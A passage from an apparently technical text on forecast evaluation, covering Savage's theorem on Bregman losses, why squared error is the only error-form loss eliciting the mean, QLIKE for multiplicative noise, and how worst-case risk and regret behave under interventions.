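Proposition 1 covers every error-form loss that elicits the target functional. A forecaster who wants the mean but does not know the shape of the noise therefore needs a loss that depends only on the error and elicits the mean for every noise distribution. Squared error does both, and any other loss that does is a constant multiple of it. If the loss can depend on more than the error, a large family of losses elicits the mean. The statistician Leonard Savage described this family in 1971.

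### Savage's theorem

A Bregman loss is built from a convex function $\phi$:

$$L(t,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(t) - \phi'(t)(y-t).$$

The loss is the height, at the outcome $y$, of the curve $\phi$ above its tangent at the forecast $t$. A convex curve never drops below its tangents, so the loss is never negative, and it is zero when $t = y$. (Where $\phi$ has a kink, $\phi'$ is the slope of any line that touches the curve there and never rises above it.) The choice $\phi(x) = x^2$ gives squared error. With $\phi(x) = e^x$, the loss depends on more than the size of the miss. It is 0.72 when the forecast is 0 and the outcome is 1, and 1.95 when the forecast is 1 and the outcome is 2.

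Every Bregman loss is consistent for the mean. Let $m = \mathbb{E}[Y]$. The term $\phi(Y)$ does not involve the forecast and cancels when we compare two forecasts, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[L(t,Y)] - \mathbb{E}[L(m,Y)] = \phi(m) - \phi(t) - \phi'(t)(m-t) = L(t,m) \ge 0.$$

The price of forecasting $t$ in place of the mean is the loss that $t$ would incur if the outcome were exactly $m$.

Savage's theorem adds the converse. Gneiting states it for outcomes in an interval and for losses that satisfy three conditions:

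- $L(t,y) \ge 0$, with equality if $t = y$;
- $L(t,y)$ is continuous in $t$;
- the derivative of $L$ with respect to $t$ exists and is continuous in $t$ wherever $t \neq y$.

Such a loss is consistent for the mean over all distributions confined to a closed and bounded part of the interval if and only if it is a Bregman loss. If $\phi$ is strictly convex, the loss is strictly consistent for the mean over all distributions under which $Y$ and $\phi(Y)$ have finite expectations.

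The conditions exclude very few losses. The first is mostly a normalization. If a loss is smallest at $t = y$ but not zero there, subtracting $L(y,y)$ makes it zero without changing the best forecast. The third allows a kink at $t = y$, so absolute error satisfies the conditions, and the theorem rules it out because it is not a Bregman loss.

The family is large even after further restrictions. For positive outcomes, one might require that a change of units, say from euros to cents, multiplies every loss by the same factor. Gneiting reports that, up to a constant multiple, this leaves the losses with

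$$L_b(t,y) = \frac{y^b - t^b}{b(b-1)} - \frac{t^{b-1}(y-t)}{b-1}$$

for any number $b$ other than 0 and 1, together with two limiting cases, $y/t - \log(y/t) - 1$ for $b = 0$ and $y\log(y/t) - y + t$ for $b = 1$. At $b = 2$ the formula gives half the squared error.

### Osband's principle

We can derive the converse half of the theorem briefly by evaluating the loss on distributions with only two possible outcomes. Gneiting calls this derivation Osband's principle, after unpublished work by Kent Osband from 1985.

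Fix a forecast $t$ and choose outcomes $a < t < b$. Let $Y$ equal $a$ with probability $p$ and $b$ otherwise, with $p$ chosen so that the mean is $t$:

$$p\,(t-a) + (1-p)(t-b) = 0.$$

If $L$ is consistent for the mean, its expected value is smallest at $t$, so the derivative vanishes there. Writing $L_1$ for the derivative with respect to the forecast,

$$p\,L_1(t,a) + (1-p)\,L_1(t,b) = 0.$$

Together the two equations give

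$$\frac{L_1(t,a)}{t-a} = \frac{L_1(t,b)}{t-b}.$$

The left side does not involve $b$ and the right side does not involve $a$. Both must equal a number $h(t)$ that depends on the forecast alone, so $L_1(t,y) = h(t)(t-y)$ for every outcome $y$. The function $h$ cannot be negative over any stretch of forecasts, because moving away from the mean there would reduce the expected loss. Since $L(y,y) = 0$, integration gives

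$$L(t,y) = \int_y^t h(s)(s-y)\,ds,$$

and if $\phi$ is a function with $\phi'' = h$, integration by parts turns this into the Bregman formula.

Suppose someone can buy an asset of unknown value $y$ at the price $s$, and buys if the forecast $t$ is at least $s$. If the price lies between the forecast and the value, she makes the wrong decision, which costs her $|y-s|$ compared with the right one. Otherwise the forecast costs her nothing. The integral adds up these costs over all prices, with weight $h(s)$ on the price $s$. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) defines a loss as canonical if it gives every threshold $s$ the same weight. For the mean, equal weights produce squared error.

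### Adding the error form

Suppose now that a smooth Bregman loss depends only on the error, so that

$$\phi(y) - \phi(t) - \phi'(t)(y-t) = \ell(y-t).$$

Differentiate both sides twice with respect to $y$, holding $t$ fixed. The result is $\phi''(y) = \ell''(y-t)$. Setting $t = y$ gives $\phi''(y) = \ell''(0)$ for every $y$, so $\phi''$ is a constant $k$ and $\phi(x) = \tfrac{k}{2}x^2$ plus a straight line. The straight line contributes nothing, because it coincides with its own tangent. What remains is

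$$L(t,y) = \tfrac{k}{2}(y-t)^2.$$

We do not need to assume that the loss has a second derivative if we start from Osband's equation. For an error-form loss, this equation is $\ell'(u) = h(t)\,u$, where $u = y - t$ is the error. The ratio $\ell'(u)/u$ does not depend on $t$, so $h$ is constant.

The exponential loss shows the two requirements in conflict. With $\phi(x) = e^x$ the Bregman loss is

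$$e^t\,(e^u - u - 1).$$

The bracket is the error-form loss from the previous section, whose best forecast for normal noise of variance $s^2$ was too high by $s^2/2$. Multiplying it by $e^t$ makes the mean the best forecast, but the penalty for a given error now grows with the forecast.

### A proof from scratch

If we assume from the start that the loss has error form, we don't need Savage's theorem. A single family of noise distributions is enough to show that squared error is the only such loss for the mean.

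Take any two positive numbers $a$ and $b$, and let the noise $e$ equal $a$ with probability $b/(a+b)$ and $-b$ with probability $a/(a+b)$. Its mean is zero. Someone who forecasts the noise with the constant $t$ has the expected loss

$$r(t) = \frac{b\,\ell(a-t) + a\,\ell(-b-t)}{a+b}.$$

If the loss elicits the mean, $r$ is smallest at $t = 0$. Setting its derivative there to zero gives $b\,\ell'(a) + a\,\ell'(-b) = 0$, or

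$$\frac{\ell'(a)}{a} = -\frac{\ell'(-b)}{b} \quad \text{for all } a, b > 0.$$

Again each side depends on only one of the two numbers, so both equal a constant $k$. Hence $\ell'(u) = ku$ for both positive and negative errors. If $\ell$ is continuous with $\ell(0) = 0$, then $\ell(u) = \tfrac{k}{2}u^2$, and $k$ must be positive for the minimum to be unique. The argument uses derivatives only away from zero, so it also rules out losses with a kink at zero.

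A loss $\ell$ weights an error of size $u$ by the ratio $\ell'(u)/u$. The best constant forecast $t$ solves $\mathbb{E}[\ell'(e-t)] = 0$, so it is a weighted average of the possible noise values $e$, each weighted by this ratio at its own error $e-t$. Only squared error weights all errors equally, which makes this average the ordinary mean.

For example, suppose the noise is 4 with probability 0.2 and $-1$ with probability 0.8. The Huber loss in the table is half the squared error for errors of size up to 2 and grows linearly beyond that threshold.

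| Loss | $\ell'(4)/4$ | $-\ell'(-1)/1$ | Best constant forecast of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Absolute error | 0.25 | 1 | $-1$ |
| Huber, threshold 2 | 0.5 | 1 | $-0.5$ |
| Fourth power of the error | 64 | 4 | 0.93 |

Absolute error and the Huber loss give rare large errors too little weight, so their forecasts of the mean are too low, while fourth-power error gives rare large errors too much weight.

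### Gauss and the normal law

Carl Friedrich Gauss solved nearly the same equation in 1809, in his treatise on the motion of planets and comets. Astronomers averaged repeated measurements of a single quantity, and Gauss assumed that this average is the quantity's most probable value. He then worked out which probability distribution of the errors makes this true.

Let the errors have density $f$ and write $\ell = -\log f$. The most probable value of the quantity is the $t$ that minimises the sum of $\ell(y_i - t)$ over the measurements $y_i$. Gauss considered $n$ measurements of which $n-1$ agree and one lies higher. If the $n-1$ lie $b$ below the average, the single one lies $(n-1)b$ above it. For the average to be most probable,

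$$\ell'((n-1)b) + (n-1)\,\ell'(-b) = 0,$$

which is the two-point equation with $a = (n-1)b$. When $f$ is smooth, whole-number multiples are enough to force $\ell'(u) = ku$. The density is then proportional to $e^{-ku^2/2}$, the normal law with variance $1/k$.

Gauss and Savage use the same algebra, but $\ell$ stands for different things. For Gauss, it is a property of the noise, and he concludes that the noise must be normal. For Savage, it is a penalty that the evaluator picks, and the noise can have any distribution with a finite variance. The uniqueness result therefore does not rely on normal errors, although people sometimes defend squared error because errors are roughly normal and criticise it when they are not.

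Gauss also assumed that the errors have the same distribution whatever the true value, which corresponds to the error form. Without that assumption, the sample average is also the most probable mean under other distributions, including the Poisson for counts and the gamma for positive amounts. Both belong to the exponential family, and *Bias-variance decompositions* (Heskes, 2025) describes how the negative log-likelihood of any member of that family becomes a Bregman loss after adding a term that depends only on the observation. The Poisson likelihood leads to the case $b = 1$ of the family $L_b$, and the gamma likelihood to the case $b = 0$. Insurers use these losses routinely. *Deep Quantile and Deep Composite Model Regression* (Fissler, Merz and Wüthrich, 2021) explains that fitting the standard models for claim sizes by maximum likelihood amounts to minimising a loss that is strictly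 consistent for the mean.

### Losses that treat forecast and outcome alike

Savage found that squared error is also the only Bregman loss that stays the same when forecast and outcome trade places, $L(t,y) = L(y,t)$, again up to a constant multiple. This result does not assume the error form. For a Bregman loss the symmetry condition rearranges to

$$\phi(y) - \phi(t) = \frac{\phi'(t) + \phi'(y)}{2}\,(y-t).$$

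The average slope of $\phi$ between any two points $t$ and $y$ must equal the average of its slopes at those points. Differentiating this condition with respect to $y$ gives $\phi'(y) - \phi'(t) = \phi''(y)(y-t)$. Swapping $t$ and $y$ and comparing the two equations gives $\phi''(t) = \phi''(y)$. So $\phi''$ is constant and $\phi$ is quadratic.

A symmetric loss need not depend only on the error $y - t$, and its best forecast need not be the mean. For positive outcomes, the loss $(\log y - \log t)^2$ is symmetric, but it penalizes a miss of 5 more when the outcome is 10 than when it is 100, and the best forecast is the geometric mean, $e^{\mathbb{E}[\log Y]}$.

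Heskes derives squared error from assumptions that do not involve the mean. If we train the same model on many random data sets, its forecast is random and independent of the outcome. The expected squared error is then the sum of the variance of the outcome, the squared distance between the average forecast and the average outcome, and the variance of the forecast. These are the noise, bias and variance terms. The noise term does not depend on the forecasts, and the variance term does not depend on the outcomes. Heskes proves that, among continuous, non-negative losses that are zero only for a perfect forecast, the losses that split in this way are the Bregman losses, possibly after a one-to-one transformation of both forecast and outcome. The only symmetric ones are squared distance and its transformed versions, such as the squared difference of logarithms. Absolute error does not split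 in this way under any transformation.

### What "up to equivalence" allows

Two losses are equivalent if they differ only by a positive constant factor and an added function of the outcome alone, because neither changes which forecast is best. Fissler and Ziegel (2019), in *Order-sensitivity and equivariance of scoring functions*, describe squared error as unique among error-form losses for the mean "up to equivalence".

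They also weaken the requirement of error form. To compare two forecasts $t$ and $t'$ we need only the difference between their losses, so it is enough that this difference stays the same when we move forecasts and outcome together:

$$L(t+c,\,y+c) - L(t'+c,\,y+c) = L(t,y) - L(t',y).$$

By Osband's equation, this implies $h(t+c) = h(t)$ for every $c$, so $h$ is constant and the loss is again squared error plus some function of $y$. Gneiting and Resin reach the same result from the price weights. Their canonical loss for the mean has translation-invariant differences because it weights all price levels equally, and they credit Savage with proving that no other consistent loss for the mean has them. For quantiles, Fissler and Ziegel obtain the pinball loss in the same way.

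Equivalence is harmless as long as we compare forecasts under one distribution. It is not harmless for a worst case over many distributions. Subtract $y^2$ from squared error, which gives

$$L'(t,y) = (y-t)^2 - y^2 = t^2 - 2ty.$$

This loss is strictly consistent for the mean and ranks forecasts exactly as squared error does under any single distribution. In the running example, though, the structural forecast $x$ now has a risk of $-x^2$ under $do(X=x)$ and 0.64 under the intervention that replaces each $X$ with $-0.8X$, so its risk is no longer constant. The forecast that is always 0 always has a loss of 0, so it is invariant. Adding a function of the outcome to the loss has also made this useless forecast minimax, since every forecast has a risk of at least 0 under $do(X=0)$.

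This happens because $L'$ measures how much worse a forecast does than a forecast of 0, so a forecast of 0 always has zero loss. Fissler and Ziegel's normalisation removes the problem by subtracting from each loss the loss of a perfect forecast. Here $L'(y,y) = -y^2$, and subtracting it restores $(y-t)^2$. Gneiting's condition that a perfect forecast has zero loss has the same effect in Savage's theorem. Under that condition, the only remaining freedom is the constant multiple, which rescales every risk equally.

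Translation invariance does not single out one loss when the outcome is a vector. For a forecast with errors $u_1$ and $u_2$ in two components, Fissler and Ziegel show that

$$\tfrac12 h_{11}u_1^2 + \tfrac12 h_{22}u_2^2 + h_{12}u_1u_2$$

is strictly consistent for the pair of means whenever $h_{11} > 0$ and $h_{11}h_{22} > h_{12}^2$. Each of these losses has the pair of means as its best forecast, but they can disagree about imperfect forecasts. If $h_{11} = h_{22} = 1$ and $h_{12} = 0$, errors of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both cost 1. With $h_{12} = 0.5$ they cost 1.5 and 0.5. An evaluator of joint forecasts, say of wind speed and temperature, therefore has to decide how errors in the two components trade off.

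The mean and variance are elicitable as a pair, although the variance alone is not. But Fissler and Ziegel prove that any sufficiently smooth, consistent loss for the pair with translation-invariant differences is a multiple of squared error for the mean plus a function of the outcome. Such a loss ignores the variance forecast, so it cannot elicit the pair.

### How much the noise may vary

Uniqueness depends on the phrase "whatever the noise". Suppose the forecaster knows that the noise is symmetric around zero, and let $\ell$ be convex with $\ell(u) = \ell(-u)$. By symmetry $e - t$ and $e + t$ have the same expected loss, so

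$$r(t) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\ell(e-t) + \ell(e+t)}{2}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}[\ell(e)] = r(0),$$

because $e$ lies midway between $e-t$ and $e+t$. Absolute error, the Huber loss and the fourth power all give $\mu^*$ in this case. (For absolute error, the minimum is unique if the noise has positive density around zero.) Proposition 1 then applies to each of them, and the forecaster can choose on other grounds, such as how precisely each loss estimates the curve from a limited sample. If the noise has a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal, the median of a large sample has about half the variance of its average. With normal noise the median has about 1.57 times the variance of the average.

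Skewed noise separates the losses. For the shifted exponential noise of the previous section, the best forecasts under a wider range of error-form losses are:

| Loss | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Absolute error | $\mu^* - 0.307$ |
| Huber, threshold 0.5 | $\mu^* - 0.266$ |
| Huber, threshold 1 | $\mu^* - 0.159$ |
| Huber, threshold 2 | $\mu^* - 0.052$ |
| Squared error | $\mu^*$ |
| Fourth power of the error | $\mu^* + 0.596$ |

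As the Huber loss's threshold grows, the loss changes from absolute error to squared error, and its best forecast moves from the median to the mean. Using absolute error here puts the forecast 0.307 below the mean, which adds 0.094 to the expected squared error, on top of a noise variance of 1. That increase is small enough to accept if the data contain recording errors. It matters more to an insurer, because premiums that are 0.307 too low on every policy create a shortfall that does not average out.

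If a loss only has to recover the mean under one skewed noise distribution, squared error is not the only choice. The mean of an exponential variable is its 0.632-quantile, whatever its scale. A forecaster who knows that the noise is a shifted exponential can use the asymmetric absolute error for that quantile and obtain $\mu^*$ exactly. If the noise is instead normal with variance 1, the same loss gives a forecast 0.34 too high.

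The proof from scratch uses only two-point noise distributions with mean zero, and among these it is enough to fix $b = 1$ and vary $a$, then fix $a = 1$ and vary $b$. Real noise seldom has only two values, but the proof still works if we replace each point with a narrow interval centred on it and spread that point's probability evenly over the interval. The mean stays zero, and if $\ell'$ is continuous away from zero, the same equation follows as the intervals shrink. So squared error is the only choice even for a forecaster who knows that the noise has a density, a bounded range and mean zero, but knows nothing about its skewness.

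## What other losses for the mean do when the inputs shift

Proposition 1 covers error-form losses, and squared error is the only such loss for the mean. Henzi and colleagues conclude that robust mean prediction "without further assumptions" has to use squared error. The proposition alone does not prove this, because its conditions are sufficient but not shown to be necessary. Another Bregman loss might still give the structural function a constant risk or the smallest worst-case risk.

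The conclusion is correct for constant risk when the noise may have any distribution. For the smallest worst-case risk, whether it is correct depends on the interventions. The structural function is minimax under every Bregman loss if the interventions cannot make the inputs depend on the noise. If they can, another forecast may have a smaller worst-case risk.

### The risk depends on the level of the outcome

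Let $m = \mu^*(x)$ be the mean outcome under $do(X=x)$, so that $Y = m + e$. The term $\phi'(m)\,e$ in the Bregman loss averages to zero, and the risk of the structural function is

$$J(m) = \mathbb{E}[\phi(m+e)] - \phi(m).$$

Suppose the noise is standard normal. For $\phi(y) = y^4$, expanding the fourth power gives $J(m) = 6m^2 + 3$. For $\phi(y) = e^y$, $J(m) = (e^{1/2} - 1)\,e^m$, or about $0.649\,e^m$.

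| $\phi(y)$ | $m=0$ | $m=1$ | $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y^2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $y^4$ | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| $e^y$ | 0.65 | 1.76 | 4.79 |

The mean is the best forecast and the noise is the same in every cell of this table. But the quartic risk of the same forecasting function is nine times as high at $m=2$ as at $m=0$.

For noise with a small variance $s^2$, $J(m)$ is approximately $\tfrac12 s^2\phi''(m)$. The risk can therefore be constant in $m$ for every noise distribution only if $\phi''$ is constant, which means the loss is squared error.

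A forecaster who knows the noise distribution has more choice. Suppose the noise is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and take

$$\phi(x) = \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{\cos(2\pi x)}{8\pi^2}.$$

This function is convex, since $\phi''(x) = 1 + \tfrac12\cos(2\pi x)$. The cosine has the same value at $m-1$, $m$ and $m+1$, so it cancels from $J(m)$, and the risk is $1/2$ under every do-intervention. The risk can change if an intervention confounds the input with the noise. For example, if cases with noise $+1$ get an input where $m = 3/4$, and cases with noise $-1$ get an input where $m = 1/4$, the risk rises to 0.58.

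Under squared error, by contrast, a forecast can be invariant even if the distribution of its errors varies with the inputs. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) calls a forecast invariant if its mean squared error is the same at every value of the forecast. This is equivalent to having the same risk in every artificial environment created by reweighting the data according to the forecast. The condition restricts only the second moment of the error, so the error can be skewed where the forecast is high and symmetric where it is low. The quartic risk at forecast $m$ with error $e$ is $6m^2\,\mathbb{E}[e^2] + 4m\,\mathbb{E}[e^3] + \mathbb{E}[e^4]$, which involves three moments of the error. Reweighting towards forecasts far from zero raises this risk even when the error is normal and independent of the inputs.

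### When interventions leave the inputs independent of the noise

Forecasting $t$ in place of the mean $m$ costs an extra $L(t,m)$ on average, so the risk of a function $\mu$ under $do(X=x)$ is

$$J(m) + L(\mu(x),\,m).$$

The second term is never negative, and it is zero for the structural function $\mu^*$, so no forecast has a smaller risk than $\mu^*$ at any $x$, or a smaller worst-case risk. This holds for every Bregman loss. It also holds if the inputs are random but independent of the noise, because the risk is then an average of the same expression over $x$.

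Under other losses for the mean, the forecast that minimizes worst-case risk need not be unique. Suppose the structural function ranges over $[-2, 2]$, the loss is quartic and the noise is standard normal. Forecasting the true mean has a worst-case risk of 27, reached where the mean is $-2$ or $2$. Where the mean is 0, a forecast of $t$ has risk $3 + 3t^4$, which stays below 27 until $t$ reaches 1.68. A forecaster could therefore predict 1.6 wherever the true mean is 0 without changing the worst-case risk. Under squared error, the same change would raise the worst-case risk from 1 to 3.56.

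If the structural function takes every real value, its worst-case quartic risk is infinite. No other function has lower risk at any $x$, so every function has infinite worst-case risk. Every forecast is therefore minimax, even one that is always 0, and the worst case gives no reason to prefer one to another. The exponential loss has the same defect.

### A counterexample with confounding

Now suppose the source of the inputs completely determines the noise. For instance, let $X$ be standard normal in training, let the noise $e$ be $+1$ when $X$ is positive and $-1$ otherwise, and let $\mu^*(x) = x$. An intervention can then assign one input to the cases with noise $+1$ and another to the cases with noise $-1$.

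Choose $\phi$ with $\phi'' = 2$ on the interval $[0,1]$ and $\phi'' = 1$ elsewhere. In terms of the buyer in the previous section, wrong decisions at prices between 0 and 1 count double. The loss is

$$L(t,y) = \frac{(y-t)^2}{2} + \int |y-s|\,ds,$$

where the integral runs over the part of $[0,1]$ that lies between the forecast and the outcome.

The structural forecast always misses by 1, so the first term is $1/2$. The second term depends on where the miss occurs. For a case with noise $+1$, it is largest at $m = 0$, where the forecast is 0, the outcome is 1, and the whole heavily weighted interval lies between them, so the loss is 1. For a case with noise $-1$, the loss is largest at $m = 1$ and is also 1. The largest risk any intervention can produce is therefore 1, which results from giving the input 0 to all cases with noise $+1$ and the input 1 to all cases with noise $-1$.

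A small change to the forecast reduces this. Add 0.1 to the structural forecast when $m$ lies in $[-0.3, 0.3]$, subtract 0.1 when $m$ lies in $[0.7, 1.3]$, and leave it alone elsewhere. The largest losses for cases with noise $+1$ are then:

| Range of $m$ | Forecast | Largest loss | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| below $-0.3$ | $m$ | 0.745 | near $m = -0.3$ |
| $-0.3$ to $0.3$ | $m + 0.1$ | 0.81 | $m$ from $-0.1$ to 0 |
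| $0.3$ to $0.7$ | $m$ | 0.955 | near $m = 0.3$ |
| $0.7$ to $1.3$ | $m - 0.1$ | 0.965 | $m = 0.7$ |
| above $1.3$ | $m$ | 0.5 | everywhere |

At $m = 0.7$, for example, the forecast is 0.6 and the outcome is 1.7. The first term is $1.1^2/2 = 0.605$. The integral of $1.7 - s$ from 0.6 to 1 is 0.36, so the two terms sum to 0.965.

Reflecting everything about $1/2$ swaps the two signs of the noise and leaves the loss and the forecasting rule unchanged, so the largest loss for cases with noise $-1$ is also 0.965. The risk is therefore at most 0.965 under every intervention, and the structural function is not minimax.

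The lowest possible worst-case risk is 0.875. We can reach it by moving the forecast a quarter of the way from $m$ towards $1/2$ whenever $m$ lies between $-1/2$ and $3/2$. For $m$ in $[0,1]$, a case with noise $+1$ then has loss $0.766 + 0.4375\,m(1-m)$, which peaks at 0.875 when $m = 1/2$. All losses for $m$ outside $[0,1]$ are below 0.79. No forecast can do better, because every forecast has a risk of at least $J(1/2) = 0.875$ under $do(X = 1/2)$ alone.

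With squared error, the structural function has the same risk under a do-intervention as in the worst case, so the lower bound from do-interventions is enough to show that it minimizes the worst-case risk. For the loss here, its worst-case risk is 1 but the bound is 0.875, so other forecasts can have a worst-case risk in between. The extra 0.125 comes from the dependence between the inputs and the noise. If an intervention set the inputs to 0 or 1 by a coin toss independent of the noise, the structural function would have a risk of only 0.75, although the inputs would have the same distribution as under the worst intervention.

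Under this loss and with this noise, the minimax forecast at $x = 0$ is also no longer the mean. The mean outcome under $do(X=0)$ is 0, but a forecast has to lie between about 0.06 and 0.17 to achieve the minimum worst-case risk of 0.875.

### Multiplicative noise

The claim about squared error rests on one more assumption, the additive noise model. For positive quantities such as insurance claims or the variance of asset prices, it is often more natural to suppose that the noise multiplies the mean:

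$$Y \leftarrow m(X)\,\eta, \qquad \eta > 0, \quad \mathbb{E}[\eta] = 1,$$

where interventions on $X$ leave the distribution of $\eta$ alone. This is one way in which the spread of the outcome can depend on the inputs. The mean under $do(X=x)$ is $m(x)$, and its squared-error risk is $m(x)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$. If $\log \eta$ is normal with standard deviation 0.5, this is $0.284\,m(x)^2$, or 0.284 when the mean is 1 and 28.4 when it is 10.

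The Bregman loss with $\phi(y) = -\log y$ is

$$L(t,y) = \frac{y}{t} - \log\frac{y}{t} - 1,$$

which people in finance call QLIKE, short for quasi-likelihood. It depends on forecast and outcome only through their ratio. When the forecast is $m(X)$ the ratio is $\eta$, and the loss is $\eta - \log\eta - 1$. The risk is therefore $-\mathbb{E}[\log\eta]$ under every intervention, confounded or not. For the lognormal noise above, it is $0.5^2/2 = 0.125$ at every level of the mean.

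A forecast of $c$ times the mean has the risk

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log\eta] + \frac1c + \log c - 1$$

under $do(X=x)$, which is smallest at $c = 1$ and nowhere else. So $m$ is the unique minimax forecast over the class of all interventions, by the argument that proved Proposition 1.

We can also apply Proposition 1 after taking logarithms. The model becomes $\log Y = \log m(X) + \log\eta$, which has additive noise. With $u = \log y - \log t$, the QLIKE loss becomes $e^u - u - 1$. In the running example, this loss gave a forecast that was too high by half the noise variance. Here $\eta$ has mean 1, so $\log\eta$ has a mean of minus half its variance, and the two offsets cancel.

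The two losses switch roles when the noise is additive. If the noise is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the QLIKE risk of the structural function is 0.144 where the mean is 2 and 0.005 where the mean is 10.

### Patton's family

Squared error and QLIKE belong to Andrew Patton's family $L_b$ from the previous section. These losses are homogeneous of order $b$, meaning that multiplying forecast and outcome by $c$ multiplies the loss by $c^b$. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) describes the order $b$ as a choice of scaling behaviour. Losses of order 0 do not depend on the scale or units of measurement, and losses of order 2 put more weight on large discrepancies.

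Osband's equation shows why there is only one loss for each order. If the loss is homogeneous of order $b$, its derivative $h(t)(t-y)$ is homogeneous of order $b-1$. This requires $h(ct) = c^{b-2}h(t)$, so $h(t)$ is a multiple of $t^{b-2}$. Squared error is the case $b=2$, where $h$ is constant, and QLIKE is the case $b=0$, where $h(t)$ is a multiple of $1/t^2$.

A loss that depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast has order 0, because it does not change when both are multiplied by the same positive constant. QLIKE is therefore, up to a constant multiple, the only Bregman loss on the positive numbers that depends only on the ratio, just as squared error is the only one that depends only on the difference.

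With multiplicative noise, the risk of $m$ under $L_b$ is $m^b$ times a constant, and only $b = 0$ makes it independent of the level. For lognormal noise with a log-standard deviation of 0.5, the risks are:

| Loss | $m=1$ | $m=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| $b=2$ (half the squared error) | 0.142 | 14.2 |
| $b=1$ | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| $b=0$ (QLIKE) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| $b=-1$ | 0.142 | 0.014 |

Patton studied volatility forecasts, where the standard model has multiplicative noise. A day's return is the volatility $\sigma$ times a random shock $z$, so the squared return is $\sigma^2z^2$. If the shock is standard normal, a forecast equal to the true variance has a QLIKE risk of 1.27 on calm and turbulent days alike. Its squared-error risk is $2\sigma^4$, so a day with ten times the usual variance contributes a hundred times as much to the average squared error. *Volatility Forecasting Using Similarity-based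 Parameter Correction and Aggregated Shock Information* (2024) recommends evaluating forecasts with QLIKE partly because additive losses unfairly penalize forecasts made in turbulent markets.

We never observe the variance, even afterwards, so evaluators use a proxy, such as the squared return or a sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day. Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, asked which losses rank forecasts in the same order with a noisy but unbiased proxy as with the true variance. Bregman losses do, because if the proxy has mean $m$, the expected loss of a forecast $t$ is $L(t,m)$ plus a term that does not depend on $t$, and this term cancels when we compare two forecasts. *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021) summarises Patton's uniqueness results. Among these losses, squared error is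 the only one that depends only on the difference between variance and forecast, and QLIKE is the only one that depends only on their ratio.

Researchers often report both squared error and QLIKE. *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* (2026), for example, uses squared error as its main loss and QLIKE as a complement, and notes that QLIKE penalizes forecasts that are too low more than forecasts that are too high by a comparable proportion. The formula for a forecast of $c$ times the mean gives an added QLIKE risk of 0.307 for predicting half the variance and 0.193 for predicting double.

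### Judging forecasts by regret

Instead of changing the loss to suit the noise, an evaluator can change the criterion. The regret of a forecast is its risk minus the smallest risk that any forecast could achieve under the same distribution. Under $do(X=x)$ the smallest achievable risk is $J(m)$, so the regret of $\mu$ is

$$L(\mu(x),\,m).$$

The structural function $\mu^*$ has zero regret under every do-intervention for every Bregman loss, and it is the only such function if $\phi$ is strictly convex. So although every forecast has the same worst-case risk under the quartic and exponential losses, only $\mu^*$ minimizes their worst-case regret. It is also the only minimizer of worst-case regret for the counterexample loss, as long as the class contains only do-interventions.

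Regret also avoids the problem with equivalent losses from the previous section. Adding a function of the outcome to the loss changes every forecast's risk by the same amount under a given distribution, which leaves the regret unchanged.

With confounded interventions, $\mu^*$ generally has positive regret even under squared error. In the training data of the running example, its regret is $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$.

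Worst-case regret can also fail to show how wrong a forecast is, and every estimated forecast is at least slightly wrong. Under the exponential loss with $\mu^*(x) = x$, the forecast $x + 0.5$ has regret $0.176\,e^x$ under $do(X=x)$, which is unbounded in $x$. The same is true of every line $x + c$ with $c \neq 0$, so errors of 0.01 and 10 have the same infinite worst-case regret. Under squared error, the regret of $x + c$ is $c^2$ at every $x$, so the worst case still separates a nearly correct forecast from a bad one. For multiplicative noise, QLIKE also separates them when the forecasts are wrong by a constant factor.

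Fissler and Ziegel show that squared error is the only loss for the mean, up to equivalence, whose regret depends on the distance between forecast and mean alone. For a smooth Bregman loss, the regrets of $m+c$ and $m-c$ are

$$\int_0^c \phi''(m+u)\,u\,du \quad\text{and}\quad \int_0^c \phi''(m-u)\,u\,du.$$

If they are equal for every $m$ and $c$, differentiating with respect to $c$ gives $\phi''(m+c) = \phi''(m-c)$. Any two numbers can be written as $m+c$ and $m-c$, so $\phi''$ is constant.

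### Ranking imperfect forecasts

Comparing two forecasts by their expected loss is the same as comparing their regrets. Every strictly consistent loss ranks the true mean ahead of any other forecast, but if both forecasts are wrong, their order can depend on which loss we use. Fissler and Ziegel point out that strict consistency alone does not justify comparing two misspecified forecasts.

The optimist and the pessimist in Gneiting's simulation, who always forecast 5 and 0.05, illustrate this. The pessimist wins under squared error. Under QLIKE, because the asset value has a long-run mean of 1, the difference in expected loss is

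$$\left(\frac{1}{0.05} + \log 0.05\right) - \left(\frac15 + \log 5\right) = 15.2$$

in favour of the optimist. Both losses elicit the mean, and both put the statistician first. Within Patton's family, the optimist and the pessimist change places at about $b = 0.95$.

Consider two forecasts for a single distribution with mean $m$. If both lie on the same side of $m$, the closer one has the lower expected loss under every Bregman loss, because the regret of the further one includes all the wrong decisions of the closer one and more. If they lie on opposite sides, the ranking depends on the weights $\phi''$ on the two sides. With a mean of 1, the forecast 0.5 has a lower expected squared error than the forecast 2, but a higher expected QLIKE loss.

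*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2020) shows that all consistent losses rank forecasters the same way if the forecasters use correct models without estimation error and their information is nested, meaning that of any two forecasters, one knows everything the other knows and possibly more. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking generally depends on the choice of loss.

The least obvious case is when the forecasters' information is not nested, because both may be reporting exactly the mean that their information implies. Suppose a shop's sales, measured as a deviation from the average, are $Y = U + V$, where $U$ is the effect of the weather and $V$ is the independent effect of a festival. $U$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The festival takes place on one day in ten, when $V = 2.7$, and on other days $V = -0.3$. One forecaster knows only the weather and forecasts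 $U$, and another knows only the festival calendar and forecasts $V$.

| Loss | Knows the weather | Knows the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Exponential, $\phi(y) = e^y$ | 1.78 | 1.17 |

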